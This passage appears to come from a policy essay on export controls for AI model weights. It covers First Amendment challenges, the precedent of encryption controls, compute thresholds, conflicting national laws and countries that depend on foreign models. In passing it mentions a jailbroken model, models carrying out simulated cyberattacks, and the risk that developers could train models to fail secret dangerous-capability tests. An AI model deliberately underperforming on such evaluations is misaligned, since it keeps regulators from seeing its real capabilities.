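| Clear standards | Officials decided case by case whether an export fitted security and foreign policy interests | A published test of what makes a model too dangerous to export |
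| A quick decision | 90 days, but no limit once officials referred a case to the President | A fixed deadline that no referral can extend |
| Prompt review by a court | None | An appeal to judges who can see the secret evidence |
| Burden on the government | The exporter had to ask, and officials could refuse without going to court | Officials must justify each refusal |

The 2025 rule would have been weak on the burden of proof, since its "presumption of denial" made most applicants prove that they deserved a licence. The *Export Control Reform Act* of 2018 still exempts licensing from the statute people normally use to challenge agency decisions in court, although they can still bring constitutional claims.

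The fourth premise is therefore strong, and courts have long accepted the second and third, but the first is much weaker. The *Bernstein* majority said that it was not treating all software as expressive, and it relied on the fact that people write source code for other people to read, which is not true of weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, compares a few lines of code for a toy model with the model's weights. A programmer can follow the code, but even an expert can't understand the weights without running or analysing the model. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, similarly conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not the weights they produce.

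Some lawyers disagree. An essay on Lawfare argues that language models have a good claim to the strongest First Amendment protection because they are built out of expression and exist to produce more of it. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) relies on the public's right to receive information and on the editorial choices companies make when they select training data and design guardrails. Both arguments apply more naturally to a model's answers than to the weights file. A researcher could add that publishing weights lets colleagues check a result, which is close to what the *Bernstein* judges valued in source code.

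Rozenshtein makes an exception for users. He notes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though nobody reads its machine code. In 2024 he thought this mattered little for weights because most people used hosted models. It matters more now that companies such as Airbnb run downloaded models themselves. The exception also suggests that the June directive was more vulnerable than a control on weights would be, because the directive deprived Anthropic's American customers of the model's answers.

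### The government's best reply

The government can accept that weights might be speech and still defend a rule by arguing that it targets what the file does. Judge T.G. Nelson reasoned this way about encryption rules in his dissent in *Bernstein*. The regulations covered encryption hardware as well as software but not printed articles, so in his view they were aimed at a tool. He would still have let Bernstein challenge the rules as they applied to his own academic work.

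If a court agrees that a rule is aimed at function, it applies "intermediate scrutiny". The government must then show that the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts speech no more than that interest requires. In 2001 another appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech and still upheld an order against distributing it. Mark and Scher note that in 2008 a court in Arizona refused to dismiss charges against an engineer who argued that code is speech after being accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* compares such rules to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it also stops protesters from burning effigies.

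If a court decides that the rule targets content, the government could fall back on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to teach peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think that a model's help with biological weapons fits this precedent, but that some courts may find the risk of humans losing control of AI too speculative.

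Based on these legal authorities, the government would probably win a case about installing a closed model on a foreign bank's servers. A licence for posting weights publicly would be harder to defend. A letter like the one Anthropic received would be harder still, because Commerce published no test for deciding which models were too dangerous. Even the defenders of safety laws on Lawfare concede that a regulator could not reject developers' safety certificates without reading them. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that a licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections because nobody knows whether weights are speech.

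### How the encryption controls ended

No higher court resolved the encryption question. In September 1999 the full Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case. Its order, *Daniel Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), withdrew the panel's opinion, so that opinion is not binding. In January 2000, before any rehearing, the Commerce Department relaxed its rules to let people post publicly available encryption source code without a licence if they told the government where it was. According to Rozenshtein, the government also settled with Bernstein.

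That April a third appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected speech. Peter Junger, a law professor, had wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. The judges sent his case back to the lower court because the regulations had changed.

Encryption controls also put American firms at a disadvantage, because for years they could freely export only weak encryption while foreign competitors sold stronger products. Cody traces the government's first retreat to 1996, when President Bill Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department, and attributes it to the impossibility of containing published mathematics. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among about 40 countries, added "intrusion software" to its list in an attempt to control hacking tools. The definition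 covered ordinary security testing, and after researchers and companies protested, Commerce withdrew its draft rule. It did not issue a narrower one until 2021.

### Why governments drop rules on weights

The two American measures were short-lived partly because of allies, customers and competitors. When BIS announced it would rescind the 2025 licence rule, it said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The European Commission had objected on the day the rule came out. Most of these complaints concerned chips, which earned far more money abroad than licences for weights, but the same rule also controlled weights, so those controls ended with it.

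The June 2026 directive lasted 18 days. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy in their contracts. Cody adds that the directive also hurt American cyber defenders. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had used the restricted model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Commerce restricted only Anthropic, so OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.5, which had many of the same abilities. GPT-5.5 had completed the UK institute's 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts, though Mythos Preview had succeeded more often.

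American companies also have a domestic argument. The industry letter on open models, published by Microsoft (2026), says that AI leadership depends on a strong open ecosystem that reaches every sector rather than on one frontier model. Commercial pressure also prolonged Safe Harbor. In both fields it favours letting files cross borders, so it tends to preserve approvals for data transfers and end controls on weights.

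### Export controls as a threat

Some officials see the freedom to impose and lift controls at will as an advantage. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is a vice chair of the White House's AI task force and handles its relations with AI companies. In an October interview reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026), Michael called export controls an appropriate way to deal with companies that do not cooperate, and cited the old limits on encryption as precedent. He said Anthropic was under controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model.

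This argument has some merit. No legislature could act in two hours, and Anthropic did agree to further safeguards before Commerce lifted the order. A threat can also work without being carried out, which avoids harming allies and customers.

But the encryption precedent suits Michael's purpose poorly, because the government lost before the panel and then gave way. The *Bernstein* judges also cited evidence that software vendors had not voiced their complaints because they depended on the licensing officials. Companies that fear a letter may also stay quiet now, and the government would then lose the criticism it needs to find mistakes. If Commerce used controls to punish a company for not cooperating, the company could argue in court that national security was a pretext.

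After the White House intervened informally over Mythos, Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who now works at OpenAI, spoke of "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Such a regime can work on a few American companies that want good relations with Washington. But it gives Washington no leverage over foreign developers, and developers can't know in advance what they may release.

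### Definitions that go out of date

Both the 2025 American rule and China's draft set a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, but the number did not mean the same thing in October 2026 as in January 2025. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that better methods had halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued for the 21 months between the two documents, the computation needed to match a model exactly at the American threshold fell to:

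10²⁶ ÷ 2^(21 ÷ 8) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵

A developer could then match that model with about a sixth of the computation and stay well outside the rule. That estimate is rough, because the researchers' range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which puts the fraction between about an eighteenth and a third.

The fixed threshold will also cover more and more models that nobody worries about. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and as budgets rise, unremarkable models will pass 10²⁶. The threshold will still miss some dangerous models.

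Encryption controls had the same defect. For years companies needed little permission to export products with 40-bit keys. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley student, used a network of computers to break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours, which showed that the strongest encryption companies could freely sell abroad gave little protection.

China's top-ten test does not become outdated in this way, but the same model can rank differently on different tests. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat every rival on a leaderboard for building web pages in July 2026, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. *China* (2026), a note by the risk consultancy AKE, reports that evaluators placed it third on several combined benchmarks. It was much further behind the best models in hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government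 test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest closed models took full control in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

Kimi K3 would qualify on most lists, so the choice of list matters more for a model ranked near tenth, whose status could change within a week. An American court would be unlikely to consider that a clear standard.

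Testing the dangerous ability directly would fit the purpose better. For example, a model would need a licence if it completed a given share of hacking tasks, which officials would revise every few months. This would require a well-staffed testing agency that kept the tasks secret, since a developer that knew them could train its model to fail.

### Opposite orders from two governments

A company that holds weights in several countries can be ordered to disclose them in one and forbidden to do so in another. Data law has produced such conflicts for years. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's demand for personal data is enforceable in Europe only if it is based on an international agreement, and China's *Data Security Law* forbids companies to give foreign courts or police data stored in China without approval. American judges do not treat such laws as final, and the Supreme Court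 held in 1987 that a French statute against handing over documents did not remove an American court's power to demand them. A company facing conflicting laws usually has to choose which penalty to risk.

The EU's AI Act could create the same problem for models. Article 92 lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that refuse. If the June directive had still been in force then, Anthropic would have needed an American licence to let a European inspector query Fable 5. A rule that covered only weights would cause less trouble, because inspectors can run most of their tests on a hosted model.

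A foreign host could face conflicting laws. Singapore's police can demand decryption keys during an investigation, while an American licence might forbid the host to release the weights to any government. A developer could avoid the conflict by keeping the key in California, so that the host has no key to hand over. Otherwise the two governments would have to agree on a procedure, as the United States and Britain did for police requests for data.

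### Countries that depend on foreign models

Countries without a frontier developer have had warnings from both suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the June directive that access to the best models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from allies. China's October draft caused similar alarm, although it would make publishing weights easy. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, describes a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open models. In the Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply but is not doing so.

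Many governments have built on open-weight models. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, written by a co-author of a CNAS index, counts 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, of which 50 are language models. Among the 40 language models whose development is disclosed, 17 teams trained a model from scratch, 19 adapted an existing open-weight model, and four did both. So 23 of those 40 depend at least partly on weights that someone else chose to publish.

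These governments cannot easily replace their suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski say that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier models. They recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own servers, pool resources with neighbours and keep open-weight models as a fallback, though they warn that this fallback is politically vulnerable.

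A government that follows this advice has less reason to help enforce an American or Chinese control. Licences for weights rely on other countries to catch hosts that pass them on, and a country that lost Fable 5 overnight may not make that a priority. It may also store copies of every strong open model while it can. The more often suppliers use their power, the harder dependent countries will work to escape it, though this will take time. According to a commentary on Lawfare, Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some control over the telecoms network that Chinese companies had built.

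### What could make a rule last

A statute would be harder to strike down or abandon than an agency rule. Mark and Scher expect courts to demand clear authority from Congress before an agency regulates something as important as AI, and no current statute mentions weights. BIS stopped enforcing the 2025 rule with an announcement, and a president could similarly revoke the order that supports the Data Privacy Framework, but only Congress could repeal a law. Because Congress works slowly, the law should set the purpose and the safeguards and leave the technical thresholds to an agency that must revise them on a schedule.

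Officials would also have to give reasons, which is difficult when the evidence is secret. The Data Protection Review Court, which the US created to satisfy the EU's judges, could serve as an example because its members can examine classified files. Developers could appeal refused licences to a similar body, preferably one protected by statute. It should publish at least a summary of its reasons and work to a deadline, since a model can go out of date while its developer waits. The law could allow immediate orders in emergencies like the one the government saw in June. These orders would expire after a few weeks unless a judge extended them.

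The hardest condition to meet is agreement among the states that supply the models. Washington and Beijing have separately chosen the same computing threshold, and neither has restricted hosted access, so they could probably agree on a definition. They are unlikely to do so through the Wassenaar Arrangement, because China is not a member and Russia can block any decision. The main obstacle would be the publication of weights. Beijing wants Chinese open models to spread, American companies want to publish their own, and each government would be reluctant to stop its developers from publishing while the other's continued.
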